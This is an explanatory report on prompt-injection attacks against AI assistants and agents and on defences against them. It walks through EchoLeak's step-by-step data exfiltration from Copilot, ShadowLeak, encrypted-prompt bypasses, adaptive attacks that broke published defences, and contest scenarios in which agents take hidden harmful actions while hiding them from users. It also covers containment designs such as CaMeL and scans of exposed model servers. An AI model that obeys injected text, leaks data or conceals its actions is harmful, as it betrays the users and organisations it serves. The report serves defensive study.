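Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a way for an outsider to steal that material by sending one email. The attack, called EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning that the victim only had to use Copilot normally. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the chain:

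1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like instructions to a human colleague and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection misses it.
2. The email is long and repeats the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it when someone asks a routine question.
3. The employee asks such a question, and Copilot puts the email in the prompt alongside internal documents.
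4. The model follows the email's instruction to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter does not recognise an alternative Markdown notation. The address stays in the answer as the source of an image.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker has chosen the address of a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.
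7. The Teams service fetches the attacker's address on the browser's behalf, and the stolen data arrives as part of that request.

The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

Much of the system worked as designed:

| Part | Layer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Network and email delivery | Infrastructure | Delivered an ordinary email |
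| Model server | Model serving | Returned an output for the prompt |
| Employee login and file permissions | Application | Kept the outsider from using Copilot directly |
| Document search | Application | Found relevant text, but mixed an outsider's email with internal files |
| Injection classifier | Application | Missed the email |
| Link filter | Application | Missed one notation |
| Browser's image policy | Application | Enforced a list that included a service able to fetch other sites |

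In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the mixing of outside and internal text as a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. This mixing was probably the most important failure, since the others only determined how the data got out. Aim Labs had already found two weaker ways to get the data out, one that required the employee to click a link and another that required them to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral report a fault in the network or the model server.

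Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind refers to a real product, not real victims.

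EchoLeak also had close predecessors. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that researchers found in the same product in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the employee still had to click it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

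### Other exits from commercial assistants

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it had found. Better filtering of links and images would not have stopped the attack. The request came from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that it could therefore be missing from the records of the user's browser and employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

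In 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis found SearchLeak, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web reports that the attack again put stolen data in an image address, this time by exploiting a timing error in how Copilot displayed its answers. The victim had to click a link.

Two more demonstrations followed in August. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click on a link let an attacker use Copilot Personal, a separate Microsoft product, to read a victim's connected accounts and send the contents to an outside server. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis knew of no exploitation.

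The other demonstration used encrypted instructions on a web page to make xAI's assistant Grok send out personal data. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that filters tend to miss such instructions because they examine the text before the assistant decrypts it. The researchers told xAI on June 3 and had received no reply when SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* appeared. According to SC Media, Grok was still leaking data in August.

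### Sinks in the support assistant

The shop's assistant has a sink at each point where software acts on the model's output:

| Where the output goes | What an attacker could cause | Check at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call parser | Output runs as code, or quoted text becomes a real call | Read arguments only as data |
| Order database | A lookup of someone else's order | Compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer |
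| Document search | Retrieval of an internal file | Limit the search to documents this customer may see |
| Fetching a linked photo | A request to a page inside the shop's network | Refuse internal addresses |
| Reply on the customer's page | A script, or an image address carrying data | Encode the output and block outside images |
| Ticket history on a staff page | A script that runs with a staff member's login | The same, applied separately to this page |
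| Outgoing email | A message to the attacker, or a link carrying data | Fix the recipient in code and remove outside addresses |

The staff page is easy to overlook. A customer who gets a script into the model's reply mostly attacks their own browser, but the script may also run in a manager's browser if the manager later opens a ticket containing that reply.

Even with a parameterised query, the model can supply the wrong order number, so the ownership check is still necessary. Letting the model write whole SQL queries would introduce the kind of flaw LlamaIndex had. The assistant does not yet run generated code, but a developer who added a calculator for partial refunds could easily recreate the LLMMathChain flaw.

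### Old flaws with a new route

Most of these sinks were dangerous long before language models. Four familiar kinds of injection and code execution account for 27 of Ma and colleagues' 41 cases (65.9 percent). MITRE's *CWE-1426* compares many prompt-injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection. In that attack, a website safely stores a malicious name in its database, and another part of the program later pastes the name into a query because its developers trusted data from the site's own records. Developers can make the same mistake with model output.

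One way to test the comparison is to imagine the attacker typing directly into the sink. Few developers would let a stranger type into a Python interpreter, but LLMMathChain did much the same thing with a model in between. Securing the interpreter fixes the flaw even if attackers can still influence the model. By this test, the flaws involving code, queries, display and parsing are largely old ones.

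Ma and colleagues object that these vulnerabilities are more than conventional injection bugs, because they arise from how model outputs and decisions affect other components. This is a fair point about how an attack reaches those components. A filter on incoming tickets can look for Python or SQL, but an attacker can describe the desired command in English and let the model write it.

EchoLeak is harder to classify. Ravia compares it to an older attack, another case of the confused deputy. The link filter and the image policy failed in ordinary ways and had ordinary fixes. But Copilot is meant to combine a person's email with their documents, and separating the two completely would remove much of what customers pay for. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal material, but concede that Copilot might then ignore relevant information.

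### What the two CWE categories cover

MITRE's CWE-1427 covers how a product builds its prompts, and CWE-1426 covers a failure to validate what the model returns. Analysts can use CWE-1427 to classify real vulnerabilities, but MITRE warns that a different category may be needed for jailbreaking or for prompts built from third-party sources, as in indirect injection. A strict reading of that warning could exclude EchoLeak, perhaps the best-known prompt injection, from CWE-1427.

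MITRE's advice on CWE-1427 also fits some cases better than others. Its first example is a program that accepts two CWE numbers, and the fix is to reject any other input. That works well, but the shop can't restrict support tickets this way. MITRE rates removing misleading or dangerous characters from input as highly effective, but the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier through its phrasing. In another example, a chatbot's instructions contain a secret. MITRE suggests telling the chatbot not to reveal it, then gives the sounder advice to leave the secret out.

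Analysts rarely label vulnerabilities as CWE-1426. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists only three. MITRE discourages analysts from assigning the label to real vulnerabilities and suggests older categories, such as code injection or improper escaping of output.

Neither category directly describes a model with too much authority. MITRE's April 2026 overview, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, lists "excessive agency" as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges. Thirteen of the 17 weaknesses in the overview are general software weaknesses. MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses.

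The same kind of mistake can therefore be filed under different CWE numbers. LangChain's Cypher flaw is filed under SQL injection (CWE-89), Langroid's under a broader injection category (CWE-74), and mcp-markdownify-server's under file exposure (CWE-552). Amazon's approval-step flaw is under CWE-1427, although its cause was arguably a permission setting that the model could change. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* also lists under CWE-1427 an October 2026 flaw in GitLab's own product that let a logged-in user insert text into an agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names. A search for CWE-1427 would find Amazon's and GitLab's flaws but miss the other three.

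## Controlled tests of prompt injection and its defences

EchoLeak showed that one email could extract data from Copilot, but not how many similar emails would have failed. To measure that, researchers build a simulated application, attack it many times under fixed conditions and calculate the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. For the same defence, this rate can be 1 percent or 95 percent, depending on how the researchers set up the test.

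### Building a test

*AutoPI* (2026) describes the usual unit of such a test as a pair of tasks. The user task is ordinary work, and the injection task is the attacker's goal together with a check that decides whether the attacker reached it. A test of the support assistant could run as follows:

1. Researchers set up a copy of the shop with invented customers and orders and a mailbox that sends nothing.
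2. They give the assistant the user task, in which a manager asks for a summary of the day's tickets.
3. They plant an instruction in one ticket, telling the assistant to email customers' addresses to an outside account.
4. After the run, a program looks in the mailbox for a message to that account. If it finds one, the attack succeeded.
5. They run the task again without the planted instruction and check whether the summary is complete.
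6. They repeat this with other pairs of tasks, then switch on a defence and start again.

Step 5 is needed because an assistant that refuses every request is secure but useless. Researchers also need to change one thing at a time, or they can't tell whether the model or the defence made the difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used a similar method, with adaptive attacks, to test 14 models.

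The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may know everything about the model, including its weights, see only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or see only the finished text. A customer of the shop would normally see only the finished text, unless the shop used a model that anyone can download.

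AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made controlled tests of prompt injection standard for agents. It has 97 user tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, and combines them with injection tasks to make 629 security cases. Its agents make fairly simple tool calls, and most researchers have run it with the same few attack texts.

Later benchmarks extend AgentDojo in several ways. *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that operate computer networks, and also describes AgentDyn, which tests more open-ended tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) pairs 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and reports 41,824 attack runs across 19 models. Public competitions differ most from AgentDojo's design because people write new attacks for each one.

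### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. Real attackers can reword an attack that fails, so Nasr and colleagues let the attacker do the same when they tested 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model break its rules.

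The researchers' automated attacks run in a loop. A language model proposes several versions of the planted text, a program scores how close each one came to success, and the best versions become the basis for the next round. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, two defences that work through the prompt had success rates as low as 1 percent, and a specially trained model, MetaSecAlign, had 2 percent. The adapted attacks raised all three above 95 percent:

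| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
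| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret phrase | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. The defence repeats the user's request, which does nothing to stop this attack because the agent treats the malicious action as part of that request. Another successful attack, against the Protect AI detector, looked like a routine note about company policy. A detector strict enough to catch it would also stop many real notes of this kind.

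These percentages describe the outcome of a long search with plenty of computing power, not the odds that a single email will work. The search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which few real attackers could see. Because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's own benchmark, their figures can't be used to rank the defences against each other. The experiment does show that near-zero rates on fixed attacks were poor evidence of security.

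People still did better than the automated search. On a selected subset of cases, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

Attackers may be gaining an advantage over defenders. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested a swarm of AI agents that exchange notes while they search for injections. The swarm found injections that work on frontier models, whereas Siren, an older adaptive attacker with public code, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. Highly capable models were much better than weaker ones at running the swarm.

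### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, whose sponsors included leading AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names.

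Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A marketing email tells the assistant to mark a contract deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. A program checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model also graded the reply.

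At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. The success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent, and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent. These rates are successful attacks divided by all attempts, and two details of that calculation may make the models look safer than they are.

The first is the requirement for concealment, which leaves out attacks that the agent reveals in its reply, even if data has already been stolen. About 16 percent of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and about 53 percent of those attempts also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5 percent. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 percent of the attempts that caused the harmful action passed that check, so the action probably occurred in about 2 percent of all attempts.

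The attack success rate counts every failed attempt, so it can be low even when participants eventually succeed. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, but participants eventually found an attack that worked in 13 of its 37 scored scenarios, or 35 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one for each of the 37. The 0.5 percent success rate against Opus 4.5 shows how often a random attempt will work, but a shop owner who wants to know whether someone can make the assistant misbehave at all needs the 35 percent figure.

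Attacks also transferred between models, mostly in one direction. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore prepare an injection against a strong model and use it on an assistant whose model they don't know. One person wrote a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

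Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack. That seems fair given how much the participants knew, but the rates average over people of very different skill, and a patient expert could do better than the average.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, which tested 22 models and also allowed direct attacks through the chat. The newer contest is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the fourth quarter of 2025 and several more up to August 2026. It also mentions a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them.

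### Rates for recent models

AI developers now publish their own injection rates. The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in July. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a robustness score for OpenAI's model from October, converted to a failure rate in the table.

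| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's score for indirect injection | 2.87% |

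OpenAI used a different test, so its figure can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5. Comparing OpenAI's own results with each other is safer. GPT-6 Sol resisted direct injection 99.99 percent of the time, so indirect injection succeeded hundreds of times more often than direct injection. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' tickets.

The zero for browser agents also has a margin of error. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to 2.3 percent of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a gap of 0.2 points between the two may mean very little. The November 9 announcement also makes the models in the table slightly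 out of date.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in simulated office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only benchmark known to have had any success against this model. Google's earlier models quickly became more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

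### One percent, a hundred times

A low rate per attempt offers little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance passes 50 percent at the 69th attempt, and an attacker can send 69 support tickets at almost no cost.

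Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an attack always succeeds on one of them and never on the other 99. The success rate is 1 percent after one attempt and still 1 percent after 100. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, show a milder version of this pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79 percent after eight. Evidently, some situations were vulnerable to the first few attempts, while others withstood a very large number. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

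A more persistent attacker might or might not exceed the 2.0 percent success rate recorded against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The rate would rise to 12.6 percent after 100 attempts if they were independent and equally likely to succeed, but it would stay at 2.0 percent if the first 15 had already achieved every break that was possible.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who notices that one phrasing nearly worked will improve the next attempt, and one who finds a general template can reuse it elsewhere. In the Gray Swan contest, successes against several models sped up somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found such a template. Over the whole contest, the total number of successes against each model still rose roughly in a straight line. This doesn't show that the attempts were independent, since hundreds of people were switching between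 dozens of scenarios.

The shop can influence n as well as p. If it suspends an account after a few failed or forbidden tool calls, the attacker has to keep opening new accounts. Suspension works badly against injections in supplier documents or web pages, because the attacker doesn't need an account to plant them and the assistant may read the same text a thousand times.

### Training, filters and containment

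The ten injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all try to prevent the model from following injected instructions, or to detect when it has. Some train the model on attacks. Others change its prompt, screen its input, or look for signs that its goal has changed. All ten rely on a model to distinguish instructions from data, which models can't do reliably.

Such defences can also make agents much less useful. In the original AgentDojo experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a detector cut the attack success rate from 58 to 8 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69 to 41 percent. *INFUSE* found that detectors built for chat worked poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings. The most effective single defence it tested was more carefully worded instructions to the agent, though their effect on usefulness varied by model. Given how Spotlighting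 and Prompt Sandwiching fared, a determined attacker would probably get round such wording.

Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. The shop could reasonably use one to block crude injections and leave fewer for its other controls to handle, as long as nobody relaxes those controls as a result.

Containment limits what an attacker can do through the model, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey malicious instructions. It doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker can't defeat it with better phrasing alone and has to find a harmful action that the design permits.

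### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known containment design. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to have a model that can't take actions read the untrusted text, while a second model takes the actions without ever reading that text.

Suppose a support manager asks the assistant to find the ticket about the broken kettle and email its author the status of the order. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

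1. The first model, called the privileged model, receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program with four steps, which are to find the ticket, get the order number from it, look up the order, and email the status to the ticket's author.
2. A separate interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model never sees the ticket.
3. To get the order number out of the customer's free text, the interpreter calls the second model, known as the quarantined model. It has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format, here a number.
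4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the system still knows that the order number came from a stranger's ticket.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that the shop has written. One rule might allow order details to go only to the customer who placed the order. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the manager.

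If the ticket contains an instruction to send all customers' addresses to an outside account, the instruction may well affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can only return a number. It cannot add a step to the program, and nothing in the program looks up addresses. At worst, the model returns the number of someone else's order, and the rule in step 5 then stops the email.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without it. This seven-point drop is modest next to the drop with the GPT-4o detector, though the experiments used different models. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

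Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security as provable, meaning that if the interpreter works correctly, no tool call that breaks the rules will run, however persuasive the injection. The proof doesn't cover rules that the shop forgot to write or wrote too loosely. It also doesn't guarantee that the content is true, so a ticket with false claims can still produce a false summary. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches an outside page once for every late order, the owner of that page can count the late orders.

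The design fits some jobs badly because the privileged model has to plan before the data is read. This works for "email the author the status" but not for "read this supplier's email and do what it asks", where the user wants the actions to depend on the untrusted text. The shop would have to break such a request into permitted actions, or have a person choose the next step.

### Fewer tools, closed rooms and human approval

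Simpler containment also helps. One defence in AgentDojo has the model read the user's request and pick the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, then removes the other tools. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to about 7 percent, and the agent completed 73 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with no defence. In 17 percent of the security cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Least privilege therefore has to extend to a tool's arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

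Isolation limits the damage an agent can do. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, tested an agent that sorts failure messages from Cypress, a tool for testing websites. A customer's note had ended up in one of those messages and so in the agent's prompt. One of the three open models tested acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, almost 95 percent, but the agent did not get past the limits placed on it. That model does very badly by the usual measure, but in this setting it was less dangerous than a model with a 0.5 percent rate and access to every order would be.

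An agent must not be able to change the limits placed on it. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that in some attacks the agent's output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox.

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard and perhaps the easiest to overrate. Meta's "Rule of Two" requires it for any agent that meets all three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions.

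How well approval works also depends on what the user sees. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. A malicious tool posed as a source of random facts, then later changed its own description so that the agent misused a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved. The user appeared to be sending an ordinary message while the agent sent their message history to a stranger. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and content, which ordinary code should read from the tool call rather than from the model's description of it.

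Workload also limits human approval. If the assistant sends 400 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer needs three hours and twenty minutes a day and will probably stop reading carefully well before the end. The shop would do better to ask for approval only for unusual actions, such as a refund above a set amount or a message to an address that isn't on the ticket.

### Will better models be enough?

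In recent tests, newer models were less vulnerable to prompt injection. After 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. The adaptive coding attack's success rate fell from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.41 percent for Fable 5. Some people read these figures as a sign that model training is solving prompt injection, and The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved it in browsers.

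*INFUSE* found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Training specifically against injection does seem to make models more robust, so progress depends on whether developers keep doing it.

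Others assume that someone will always fool the model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In guidance from March 2026, as Penligent summarises it, OpenAI compared the most effective attacks to social engineering and advised developers to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. The comparison fits because decades of training have not made office staff immune to fraud, so companies require a second signature on large payments.

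The two sides disagree mainly about the attacker. Against someone who tries 15 times and gives up, an attack success rate of 2 percent may be good enough for many jobs. Against an organised attacker with a swarm of agents, the same model gives much weaker protection, and better models will improve the swarm too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

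The shop can choose most of its defences by considering how much harm each action could do. A poor summary from a fooled model wastes a few minutes, so a well-trained model and a filter are probably enough for summaries. Refunds and bulk access to customer data need limits outside the model, even if the measured attack success rate is zero, because those limits keep working when the shop switches to a cheaper model or an attacker finds a new template.

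### From a laboratory rate to a yearly number

Every rate above applies only once an attack has reached the system. How often that happens depends on what attackers want, how many systems they can reach and whether easier methods would work, none of which laboratory tests can measure.

The gap is large enough to outweigh differences between models. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 tickets a day, or 365,000 a year, and an injection in a ticket succeeds 2 percent of the time. The shop should expect about 0.7 successful attacks a year if one ticket in 10,000 contains an injection, and 73 if one in 100 does.

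The higher figure could be realistic. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected indirect injection in close to 1 percent of the prompts it observed in 2026. But a detection may be a false alarm or a researcher's test, and Check Point's customers may attract more attacks than an ordinary shop. Still, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

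Laboratory rates can be too low or too high. The Gray Swan contest gave participants only one turn, while a real attacker could write to the assistant for weeks. But participants also knew which tools and records to target, which an outsider would first have to discover. The size of both effects is unknown, so the shop can use these rates to choose between models or to check that a new version is no worse than the last, but not to forecast how many break-ins it will have.

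## Exposed systems, exploited flaws and breach reports

Internet scans count the AI systems that outsiders can reach. Most cannot show whether anyone has broken in, but a November 2026 scan found signs of unauthorized access on more than half of the open Ollama servers it covered.

### How scanners recognise a model server

A scan for Ollama servers takes only a few steps:

1. The scanner tries to connect to port 11434, Ollama's default, at a large number of internet addresses.
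2. If something answers, the scanner reads the reply. According to *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), Ollama returns a short line of text stating that it is running, while vLLM returns a standard error message on port 8000.
3. The scanner asks for the list of installed models. A valid list confirms that the program is Ollama and that strangers can use it without a login.

An open port 11434 does not prove that a device runs Ollama, because any program can use that port. The IPv6 study therefore required evidence of both Ollama and a model, and it confirmed a single Ollama server. The study covered routers and similar devices, where few people would run Ollama.

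Scanners can also search by name. Intruder, a security company, searched the public logs of website encryption certificates for host names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were typical of popular AI tools, and collected just over two million hosts. This works because people tend to name machines after what they do, but it would miss a model server named "test7".

### Seven thousand servers or 300,000

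Published counts of open Ollama servers differ by a factor of about 40. The security company Rapid7 counted 7,675 on November 10, 2026, as Cornelißen reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives about 12,000 for February. A joint scan by SentinelOne and Censys, described in SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,000, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) cited the security company Cyera's figure of more than 300,000.

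Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Girnus and colleagues searched with Shodan, an index of internet-connected machines, from September to mid-December 2025. Nearly 230,000 machines hosted Ollama at some point in that period, but only about 113,000 responded as expected to simple status queries. A count over the whole period also includes servers that ran for only a day, and may count a server twice if its address changed.

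The wording of a search also affects how many servers it finds. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a Shodan query that Cisco had run in September 2025. The query returned 1,139 servers for Cisco and over 25,000 in April 2026. insecurestack attributes some of the increase to better indexing but doubts that indexing explains all of it. Indexing may well explain most of it, since Girnus and colleagues confirmed about a hundred times as many servers as Cisco within a few months of Cisco's search.

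Counts that one company repeats using the same method are better evidence of growth. Censys found that the number of exposed AI tools rose by more than 60 percent in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). But a single supplier's practices can still distort a total. Girnus and colleagues found over 35,000 exposed copies of ComfyUI, an interface for image-generating models, and suspect that one cloud provider installs it automatically on every inference server.

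Operators sometimes open Ollama to the internet without knowing it. Suppose a developer at the shop runs Ollama in Docker, a common container program, with the example command from Ollama's documentation. That command makes Ollama's port reachable from other machines. Blocking the port in ufw, a widely used Linux firewall, has no effect because Docker routes traffic around the firewall, as Cornelißen explains. Binding the port to the machine's local address solves the problem.

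Researchers at Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private network connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 percent of which had a web login in front of them, according to Paganini (2026) in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*. Scanners cannot reach servers behind private networks, so the total leaves out the best-protected systems and the percentage does not describe AI systems as a whole.

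SentinelOne and Censys also found that 48 percent of the Ollama hosts they studied supported tool calling, and they treat these hosts as more dangerous. The added danger seems overstated for Ollama alone, because the tools run in the owner's application and an outsider who sends requests directly to Ollama doesn't reach them.

### Signs of earlier visitors

An open Ollama server lets anyone add, copy or delete models, so its model list can show signs of outside access. Rapid7 found such signs on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8 percent. On 3,091 servers, it found model names that look like markers, such as names containing the word "beacon", and some included the server's own address. It found models loaded from a bare numerical address on 1,817 servers, and models from free tunnels or throwaway storage sites on 1,721. Many servers had more than one of these signs.

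Such an entry suggests that the server carried out a stranger's command. If the server loads a model from a stranger's address, the stranger also learns that it can make outgoing connections. Unauthorised access counts as an incident even if nothing else happens, so more than half of the servers may have had one, based on this evidence.

The harm is much less certain. Fifty-five servers had entries containing encoded paths to files such as password lists, but the entries don't show whether anyone obtained those files. Some of the markers may come from security researchers, and some of the servers may be decoys. Another 1,190 servers had models named after commercial ones such as GPT-4. These were presumably small models that had been renamed, which an owner could also do to make them work with a program that expects GPT-4. Visitors can also delete entries afterwards, so a clean list doesn't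 show that a server was left alone.

Rapid7 found embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers used for document search, on 28 percent of the servers. It suspects that many of these servers connect to internal documents, which an intruder might be able to reach. It also found that 79 percent of the servers listed models that run in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use these models on the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many owners had signed in.

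Open databases expose documents more directly. Girnus and colleagues found 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a vector database. They used a local model to categorize a sample of the stored documents without any person reading them, and it labelled some as personal or corporate data. They advise treating this result with great caution. They also found that exposed Ollama and Chroma servers were usually set up around the time their software version was released, which suggests that people install them once and never update them.

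### Gateways and tool servers

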